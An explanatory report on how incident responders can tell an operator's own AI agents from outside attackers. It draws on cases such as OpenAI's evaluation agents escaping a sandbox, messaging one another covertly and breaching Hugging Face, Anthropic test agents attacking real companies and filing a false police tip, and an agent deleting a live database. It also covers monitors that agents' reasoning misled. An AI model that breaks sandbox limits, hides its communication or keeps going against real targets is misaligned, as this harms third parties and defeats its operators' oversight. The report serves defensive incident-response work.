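# Telling your own autonomous agents apart from adversaries during a live incident

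## What does a responder have to decide, and why is it hard?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and test software, handle invoices, answer customers and probe their own defences for weak points. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The more capable agents can break into computer systems, use passwords they find and work as fast as any attacker's software, so an operator can now face a security incident without knowing whether an intruder or one of its own agents caused it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion by an agent system that the company could not identify. Four days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that the agents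 were its own.

A responder investigates and contains a security incident while it is under way. Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a monitoring tool at a company raises an alert. A process (a running program) on one of the company's servers is reading a series of credentials, which give whoever holds them access to a system: database passwords, the keys to the cloud account, and the token used to release software updates. The responder on call does not recognise the process. They check the log, which records what each account did and when, and find that the process is running under the account of a developer who went home at six.

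That log entry shows which credential was used, but not who or what was using it. The developer may have been working late or may have left an agent running overnight, or someone may have stolen the password. The responder has to judge who or what caused the incident, which is called attribution. If it was the company's own agent, the responder also has to know its remit, meaning the tasks, systems and actions its operator has authorised. Somebody might have asked the agent to read every secret on the server to make an inventory of old passwords before an audit, or it might have read them when nobody at the company had asked for that or would have allowed it.

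### Four possibilities

The process could be any of four things, and for each the responder needs two answers.

| What is reading the secrets | Whose is it? | Did the company authorise the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| An own agent within its remit | The company's | Yes |
| An own agent outside its remit | The company's | No |
| An own agent, or its credentials, in an outsider's hands | The agent or its key is the company's, the purpose is the outsider's | No |
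| An outsider with no such link | Someone else's | No |

Responders have to decide both who runs an agent and whether it is authorised to do what it is doing, and they can easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders correctly traced suspicious activity on an internal network to one of the company's own evaluations, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. But agents under evaluation had gained administrator control of an internal server the day before. Agents that the company does not run may also have its permission to act, for example when a firm hired to test its defences brings its own.

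An agent's access rights are a poor guide to what it is supposed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical agent whose job is to install software patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its access rights allow both. A responder who checks only whether the agent had the access rights to delete the logs would find nothing wrong.

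There is now an official definition for cases where an operator's own agent acts outside its remit. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document of the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Including implicit policies is important because few operators will have written down every password an agent should leave alone. The agent does not need a hostile purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off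 security updates because they force restarts.

NIST classes the same action differently if an adversary is behind it. If the agent read the secrets because an email it was processing contained hidden instructions (prompt injection), its actions count as instructed and the event is at root an attack. An outsider may also bypass the agent and steal its keys, which is easier where organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. The definition therefore depends on who gave the instruction, which the responder cannot see during the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to it, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded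 under the name of a trusted agent.

An outsider with no link to the company's agents may be a person or another agent. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a CISA alert about software that attackers use to run their own agents. According to CISA, the software lets attackers work faster and against more organisations, but they use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses. The responder therefore has no new kind of trace to look for.

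How a responder classifies an agent also depends on which organization the responder works for. The same agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, but to OpenAI they were its own agents acting outside their remit. Under NIST's definitions, a control incident has an AI system as its source and a cybersecurity incident has a system or information as its target, so a single event can be both.

### The two errors

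A responder can take an own agent for an outsider, or an outsider for an own agent.

Suppose a responder mistakes one of the company's own agents, which has strayed from its task, for an outside attacker. They block foreign network addresses, reset the developer's password and search for a hole in the outer defences. But the agent runs inside the company, and whatever system started it may restart it with fresh credentials. The agent keeps reading data while the team looks for an intruder, and nobody calls the one colleague who could stop it. By the next day the company may have accused a competitor or a former employee because of traces its own software left, and it may have called the police. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, which are sensible steps for a victim facing an unknown attacker. Once the operator was known,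 the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stated that "there was no external adversary".

A milder form of this error happens every day. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts that the security company Intezer collected from many businesses. About 73,000 involved AI tools or agents, and the monthly number of these grew by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these AI-related alerts, 94.1% came from legitimate activity, 5.8% from a genuine exposure without a break-in, and 0.02%, or about fifteen alerts, from real attacks. None of the attacks came from a company's own agent. Fishbein warns that a team that treats every agent action as a possible intrusion will exhaust itself and overlook the exposures that matter.

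Taken at face value, a rate of 0.02% means that examining every such alert by hand, purely to catch attacks, is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than 5,000 times as much as an examination. The responder in the example can take little reassurance from that rate, because the figures cover every alert involving AI, including installers of chatbot software and phishing emails that use AI brand names. An unknown process going through the company's secrets at night is a far worse sign than an installer. Intezer, which sells automated alert sorting, also sorted these alerts itself.

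The opposite error is to mistake an intruder for your own agent. After thirty false alarms, a responder who sees an agent's name in the log may dismiss the alert and go back to bed. By morning, the intruder could have every credential on the server, each giving access to another system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a hijacked agent to a disloyal employee because it can copy data out and disable defences while appearing to function normally.

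Efforts to reduce the first error can make the second more likely. Automated systems closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data before any analyst saw them, and Fishbein's first recommendation is to tune the noisiest detection rules so that routine agent work doesn't trigger them. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* agrees about some rules but recommends leaving others alone, because the activity they catch is risky whoever starts it. Sophos is probably right about rules that protect secrets, since any exception a company makes for its own agents also helps whoever steals an agent's key.

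### Why an agent at work looks like an attack

Until recently, if a user's machine did something suspicious and the user knew nothing about it, the responder could assume that an attacker had probably taken it over. As Fishbein points out, agents have made this assumption unreliable because they run on the user's machine with the user's credentials, often without the user knowing what they did. Their actions leave no sign of a break-in. The responder must first work out whether an agent was acting at all, then whether anyone had tampered with it.

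Agents also use the same methods as intruders. Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos counted the Windows machines on which its software blocked an action started by a coding agent. Measured by machines, rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs another 28.8%. One frequent cause was an add-on that lets an agent operate a web browser and decrypts login data saved there, as password thieves do. Sophos judged that the activity was almost certainly harmless but that the rule had fired correctly.

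In another Sophos case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download an installer for the programming language Python from the official site. Sophos blocked the Windows utility it was using, the agent tried variations, and about ten minutes after the first attempt it switched to a different utility, which Sophos also blocked. A change of method used to point to a live intruder, because a simple script gives up when a command fails. Harmless agents now change method routinely, so defenders can no longer rely on that clue. Sophos calls its analysis a first pass. The data cover a single week and show which alarms agents set off, but not how often a given agent sets one off. Even an analyst with time to think cannot always explain an agent's behavior. When the AI code editor Cursor tried to place a script among the programs that Windows starts automatically, Sophos could not establish why.

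A responder can use speed to detect an agent but not to tell whose it is, because attackers' agents work at the same pace as the company's own. Thousands of actions in an hour rule out a person typing, and SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". Both kinds of agent can also act faster than the people watching can follow. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through.

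The account in the log may belong to someone who had no part in the activity. OpenAI's agents worked partly through a credential that many of them shared and partly through strangers' accounts, using credentials they had found exposed on the internet. An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of its task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that operators cannot always see these chains. The developer in the example may have started an agent that started another, which is now reading the secrets in the developer's name. Rerunning the task is not a reliable test either, because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt.

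### The military comparison

Armed forces have long had to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether an approaching aircraft or vehicle is one of theirs. They call it fratricide when they attack their own or allied forces after mistaking them for the enemy. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a radio challenge that only friendly craft can answer with the correct code. Blue-force tracking shows the reported positions of friendly forces on a shared map.

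Systems similar to both of these have been proposed for AI agents. An agent identity, a name bound to a cryptographic key so that others can check it, would let an agent answer a challenge much as an aircraft does. A register linking these identities to operators and contacts would give a responder something like the shared map. The military systems have been in use for decades, and investigators have examined their failures in detail, whereas people have dealt with agents in live incidents for only a very short time.

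The comparison with air defence fits the question of who owns the process better than the question of what it is allowed to do. An air-defence crew holds fire once it learns an aircraft is friendly, but a responder who learns that the process belongs to the company still has to find out whether it should be reading those secrets and whether somebody else is directing it.

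## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face investigate the same intrusion without knowing it?

OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI uses it to learn how dangerous a model could be. To measure a model's full ability, the company runs the test without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model took part, and the internal model did most of the work. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment (a sandbox) without internet access.

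The agents shared one server, Artifactory, which they used to fetch software packages. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where they used exposed credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. All of OpenAI's early alarms concerned Artifactory, and the server's name later appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

### Before the intrusion

In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the Artifactory server. The first came from an agent asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and replied, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI has not published what the team did about it.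 On 26 May, agents also used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged something in the research network probing machines for open connections. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the agents continued.

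The responders had probably missed the agents' administrator control, since OpenAI lists the evidence for it only among the findings of 5 July.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed odd activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands on the server. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted their access. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI does not say outright whom the responders held responsible, but they evidently understood that the company's own agents were involved, since they cut back the agents' access.

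The rebuild also wiped the message board. The incident response leaders did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

### The intrusion and the public notice

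OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. The first confirmed breach came at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's servers returned confidential data to an agent. Agents ran their first command there at 16:07. By Monday they had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines and copied four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack.

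Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. In its public notice of Thursday 16 July, the company dated the discovery to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or soon after. The agents therefore had most of a weekend before the company noticed them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which may not have happened that weekend.

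Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The long extract in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explains why the intruder was hard to identify. The agents had taken over a sandbox that belonged to a customer of an outside cloud provider and ran the whole campaign from there, so anyone who traced the traffic ended up at an unrelated party's machine. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, so Hugging Face had to decipher part of this evidence before reading it.

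On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. The system seemed to be built on security-research software, but Hugging Face did not know which model it used. Its notice said the model could be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available one without safeguards. Hugging Face referred throughout to an attacker and did not raise the possibility that a test had escaped its operator's control.

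It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not publicly blame any company or country. That restraint was valuable. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Wrongly blaming a foreign culprit during those four days could have done similar damage.

### How the investigations were joined

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It thought it might be a victim, and wrote as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. The later technical report gives the 17th, which is probably right.

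At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. This burst of activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI saw no sign of a connection at first. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model and were reusing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. No alarm at OpenAI had led anyone to the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company discovered because its agents went on to attack OpenAI itself.

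Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

The investigation led to an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been using a leaked credential to store files in one customer's account there. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that OpenAI preserved from this account. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials and disable the old ones.

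Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them because the intruder it had announced on 16 July had taken them. It added that it had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

The credentials alone would not have proved that the two companies were investigating the same incident. An outside attacker could have stolen them first and stored them somewhere that OpenAI's agents later searched, and these agents were good at finding other people's credentials. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that a shared incident was possible. The shared storage account made coincidence much less likely, and the server name tied the activity to OpenAI's own network. Together, the evidence was strong, but OpenAI still described the connection that day as likely rather than certain.

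OpenAI went public the next day. According to its August account, it had detected an attack on its own systems that came after the one on Hugging Face's servers, and it learned that the two were connected only by talking to Hugging Face. But its first statement reads as if OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face, because it says the security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" directly after describing that attack (OpenAI, 2026).

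### How long it took

OpenAI has published the date of the match, 20 July, but not the hour, so where the starting time is known, the table gives a range that covers the whole day.

| Counted from | Start (UTC) | Time until the match |
|---|---|---|
| The alert that OpenAI traced to its own evaluation | 27 June | 23 days |
| First confirmed breach at Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 8.8 to 9.8 days |
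| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July, 14:14 | 6.4 to 7.4 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice | 16 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's enquiry as a customer | 17 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 12 to 36 hours |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. That is correct if one counts from the end of the intrusion, which began about nine days before OpenAI learned of it.

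More than eight of those nine days passed before OpenAI received the alert that started its search. Responders then needed at most a day and a half, so faster forensic work could have saved only hours. Starting the search earlier could have saved days, and Hugging Face's notice, which had been public for three days before the alert, could have prompted OpenAI to do so.

### Two different failures

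In June OpenAI knew that the agents were its own and let them continue, whereas in July it did not realise that its agents had harmed somebody else. These failures need different remedies. A better way to identify agents would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders had already identified them correctly.

OpenAI has not explained the June decision. The responders had found that the agents were using a shared company server, which was not one of their assigned targets, to reach other parts of the network. This was plainly outside the agents' remit, but the responders seem to have considered the alert explained because they knew whose agents they were. A plausible defence of the decision is that ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so responders would expect some suspicious traffic during the test, and stopping a large evaluation wastes work.

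Stopping the run would probably not have protected Hugging Face by itself, though it might well have prevented the outage of 4 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to evaluations that started after the rebuild, and they got out through a different flaw. By then OpenAI had gone further than stopping a run by rebuilding the server and revoking credentials, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. The internal model had also been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. To prevent the July intrusion, OpenAI would have had to keep its cyber evaluations switched off until it understood why separate agents were cooperating and how they were getting out.

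OpenAI had enough information to ask those questions on 5 July, but the people deciding whether to restart did not know about the message board. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The July failure is easier to excuse because OpenAI believed it had closed the agents' way out. Hugging Face's description of an automated intruder could also have fitted many attackers, and its notice contained no server name or account that an operator could look up in its own logs. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

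Still, the notice contained details that OpenAI could have recognised. It described a large group of agents, apparently built on security-research software, working from many short-lived sandboxes over a weekend, which the notice's date suggested was probably 11 and 12 July. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test that week. Ten days before the notice, it had rebuilt a server because agents on the same test had taken control of it. Few organisations matched the description so well. Somebody at OpenAI could reasonably have asked on 16 July whether the company's own agents were responsible, and searched the logs for that weekend. OpenAI has not mentioned anyone doing so.

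### Clues that could have closed the gap sooner

The earliest decisive clue was on OpenAI's own server. At 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first confirmed breach and about two days before Hugging Face detected the intrusion, agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to the message board on Artifactory. A search of the server for credentials that did not belong to OpenAI might have found them. That search would not have been simple, because after the rebuild the agents wrote their messages into folder names instead of files, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know there were messages to look for. OpenAI has since tested its newer monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, against these events and concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

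Hugging Face had the clue that was easiest to act on, the name of OpenAI's server. Investigators can use a server name to find the organisation to contact, even if they don't know which model is involved. If Hugging Face had already found the name when OpenAI wrote to it on 17 July, asking OpenAI about it could have connected the two investigations three days earlier.

Hugging Face may not have found the name by then. It had thousands of actions to work through, many of them encrypted, and OpenAI records only that Hugging Face reported the name on 20 July. Even with the name, Hugging Face had good reason to call OpenAI but not enough evidence to accuse it, and could sensibly have concluded that OpenAI was another victim. The intruder was already working from one stranger's sandbox, so it might have been passing through OpenAI's server as well.

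There were also signs that the agents were taking a test. The logs that Hugging Face recovered included answers submitted to an evaluation. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the logs were also full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware. An ordinary thief with such broad access would probably have opened more customer content than the agents did, which was only five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym.

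These traces could have narrowed the suspects mostly to AI developers and researchers, but not to OpenAI specifically, because the ExploitGym paper and code are public and anyone with a capable model can run the test.

These details would have been even more useful in the public notice. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets", without giving their subject. If it had added that some of them concerned ExploitGym, the people at OpenAI who were running ExploitGym that week would have had an obvious reason to check. Hugging Face may have had good reasons for holding this back. It was still working out whose data the intruder had seen, and victims often keep such details from an attacker who may return. Of all the missed opportunities, this one would have been the easiest to take, and Hugging Face did not need to suspect anyone in particular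 to take it.

The Organization 1 account was useful mainly as confirmation. Agents stored files there from 9 to 13 July, and both companies eventually found it, but OpenAI identified it only after the alert of 19 July. Until the companies shared their findings, each could tell from the account only that an intruder was using a third party's storage.

### Gaps in the published accounts

Several of these judgements depend on facts that neither company has released. OpenAI has not published who advised against stopping the run on 27 June, what that person had been told, or whether any rule covered the case. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell exactly how the company described the agents' remit, although it has said it never intended them to leave the sandbox.

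Hugging Face withheld internal server names from its July timeline and has not said when it first saw OpenAI's server names. Neither company has released the messages they exchanged on 17 July. The public record therefore does not show whether Hugging Face overlooked the connection that day or did not yet have the evidence for it.

No independent reviewer has published a review of how OpenAI handled the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read more than a thousand records of what the agents did, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm it had brought in, validated key findings, but it does not say whether these included the decision of 27 June.

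The two companies' accounts agree well where they overlap. The first action Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 on 9 July, and OpenAI reports that agents were sharing access to the outside sandbox about an hour later. But OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give.

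## Who noticed in the other known incidents, and how long did it take?

OpenAI learned what its agents had done at Hugging Face because the victim detected an intrusion and the two companies later compared their findings. In several of the incidents Anthropic has published, the victims noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The cases differ in who noticed first, what they suspected, how they learned otherwise and how long the delay was. The delay runs from the agent's action until its operator knew that one of its own agents was responsible.

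### Alibaba's firewall alerts

The clearest case of developers suspecting an outsider when their own agent was responsible happened at Alibaba, a Chinese company. The developers were training ROME, an agent for programming and similar tasks, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training process rewards successful attempts. The attempts were supposed to stay inside a sandbox.

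According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, the first sign of trouble was a burst of violations from the training servers, which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged early one morning. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers initially treated this as "a conventional security incident", thinking that someone had misconfigured the rules for outgoing traffic or that an outsider had broken in.

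Both guesses were sensible. Intruders often mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers to make money from stolen computing power, and a training team has little reason to expect this from its own model. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes contained the agent commands that had caused the traffic. None of the tasks had called for mining or the remote connection the agent had opened to an outside address.

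A single matching time would have been weak evidence, because an agent in training may run code for much of the day and an intruder's traffic could easily overlap with it. If the agent were running code half the time, one unrelated burst would have an even chance of overlapping, but the chance of all ten overlapping would be less than one in a thousand. The repeated matches were therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, and the commands in the logs confirmed that the traffic came from the agent. A responder who sees only one burst has to check the command logs straight away.

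*Let It Flow* does not date the episode or say how long the developers held their first suspicion, except that it outlasted several recurrences. They corrected themselves without outside help because they had both the firewall alerts and the training records. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only one of those two kinds of evidence, so neither could have compared them alone.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

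After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of the search to Thursday 23 July. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding the first suspicious records, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs.

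The agents had been taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open, and the agents ended up attacking real organisations.

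In one incident, agents in four runs attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. They extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and the agent used credentials from that company to get further into its systems. In a third incident, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

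Anthropic notified the three organisations on Monday 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published its report three days later. Neither had detected the activity, and they might never have done so on their own. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to discover it, depending on the day in April.

PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. This protected anyone who might have installed it later, but it did not lead anybody to Anthropic. The agent had registered its PyPI account with a disposable email address, from which an investigator would have learned very little.

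The victims understandably missed the intrusions, because the agents used basic, well-known methods and any organisation with a public website receives such attempts all the time. If a victim had noticed, it would have correctly concluded that an outsider had broken in. Somebody had to look at the test records to learn that the intrusion came from a test gone wrong.

Anthropic had held those records since April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of transcripts (the full records of what an agent wrote and did) afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, and a small sample would very likely miss all of them. A random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a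 random 10% about a 47% chance. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. Even if the sample had included one of the six, the reviewer would still have had to recognise that the target was real.

The July search of the records, which Anthropic ran with an AI agent, missed a fourth incident. On 9 September the company reported that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, also during one of Irregular's tests. The search had passed over a set of transcripts from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August, six to eight months after the incident, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

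After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Anthropic attributes the gap in the July search partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That choice was defensible, because the company sent its warnings within four days of starting to look, and searching hundreds of millions of transcripts might have delayed them for weeks. But it meant that the organisations attacked in January heard even later. An operator that finds three incidents in a day has good reason to warn those victims at once, but little reason to assume it has found every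 incident.

As at OpenAI, nearly all of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone started looking. Anthropic started because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and without it the April incidents could have stayed unnoticed in the archive for much longer.

Anthropic recognised the agents as its own in a day, but took nearly seven weeks to decide how far they had strayed from what it wanted. In its July report, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the agents had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after researchers restarted the agents from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the PyPI package, mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence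 was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

The test instructions had made the second judgement harder. None of them specified which systems were in scope, so nobody could check the agents' actions against a written remit.

The same bias can mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the one that reads an agent's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI incident because it, too, accepted the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI's newer monitoring also reads agents' reasoning, so it may make the same mistake with a different model.

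### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, a week after the first confirmed breach at Hugging Face, an Anthropic agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website that collects information about unsolved killings for the Philadelphia police. The agent's assignment was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It wrote as someone who might know something about one of the murders.

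According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not explicitly list false evidence in a murder case, but a person would probably have understood that it counted as destructive.

The false tip was marked as spam and went no further. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip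 and another nine to alert the police, 81 days in total.

The nine days are harder to excuse than the 72, because by then Anthropic knew what had happened and whom to call. In July it had warned the victims three days after identifying the incidents. It may have wanted to handle a larger group of cases together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unwanted action, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

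The spam marking limited the harm, but it also left nobody at the police department with a reason to ask who had sent the tip. If a detective had believed it, the police would have looked for a human witness who did not exist. They would have been unlikely to suspect an outside attacker, and even less likely to suspect an AI company.

The September search of 481 million transcripts was not well suited to finding a case like this either. It was meant to find intrusions as serious as the four already known, and its first pass looked for signs of internet access, which are ordinary in the records of a web-browsing agent. Anthropic regards the cases in its October report as much less severe than those four, but it has turned off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

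### Other companies' tests

Irregular's tests also led to intrusions by other developers' models. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's service during an evaluation. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

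It is unclear who noticed the intrusion Meta disclosed, what they first made of it and how long it took. Huo (2026), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Even the date of the disclosure is uncertain. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, put it at 5 August in a letter to Meta's chief executive, and named the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Fortune (2026) reported that the technology publication The Information broke the story on Thursday 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it.

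Meta may have found out through Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about the three incidents on 27 July, and an obvious next step would have been for Irregular to check the tests it had run for other customers. If Meta did find out this way, the supplier recognised the problem because it knew which operators had used the faulty environment, without any victim having to notice. Neither company has confirmed this.

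Google had similar incidents in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. Willison quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's model entered protected systems in three cases and ended each intrusion after identifying the systems as a real company's. Google knew of the incidents by July, so it took at most about three months to learn of them. It did not make them public until the newspaper asked, and said they had not warranted disclosure.

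The organisation that has to recognise an agent may not be the one that built the model. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute was running the agent, an investigator who started from the model's name would have contacted Anthropic first, and Anthropic might have had no record of the run.

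### Cases in which the agent was known at once

In two incidents from the spring of 2026, it was clear who was responsible. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental software, along with its backups. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran in the code editor Cursor on a Claude model. It hit an obstacle during a routine task and tried to fix it using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane knew which agent had done it and asked it for an explanation.

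In March, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Information reported the incident and Meta confirmed it. Meta said the colleague knew the answer came from a bot because the post was labelled.

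Both agents had acted outside their remit and done damage, but these cases were easier because a particular person had just given the agent a job and was around to see the result. PocketOS also lost its own data, so it did not have to wait for an outsider to complain.

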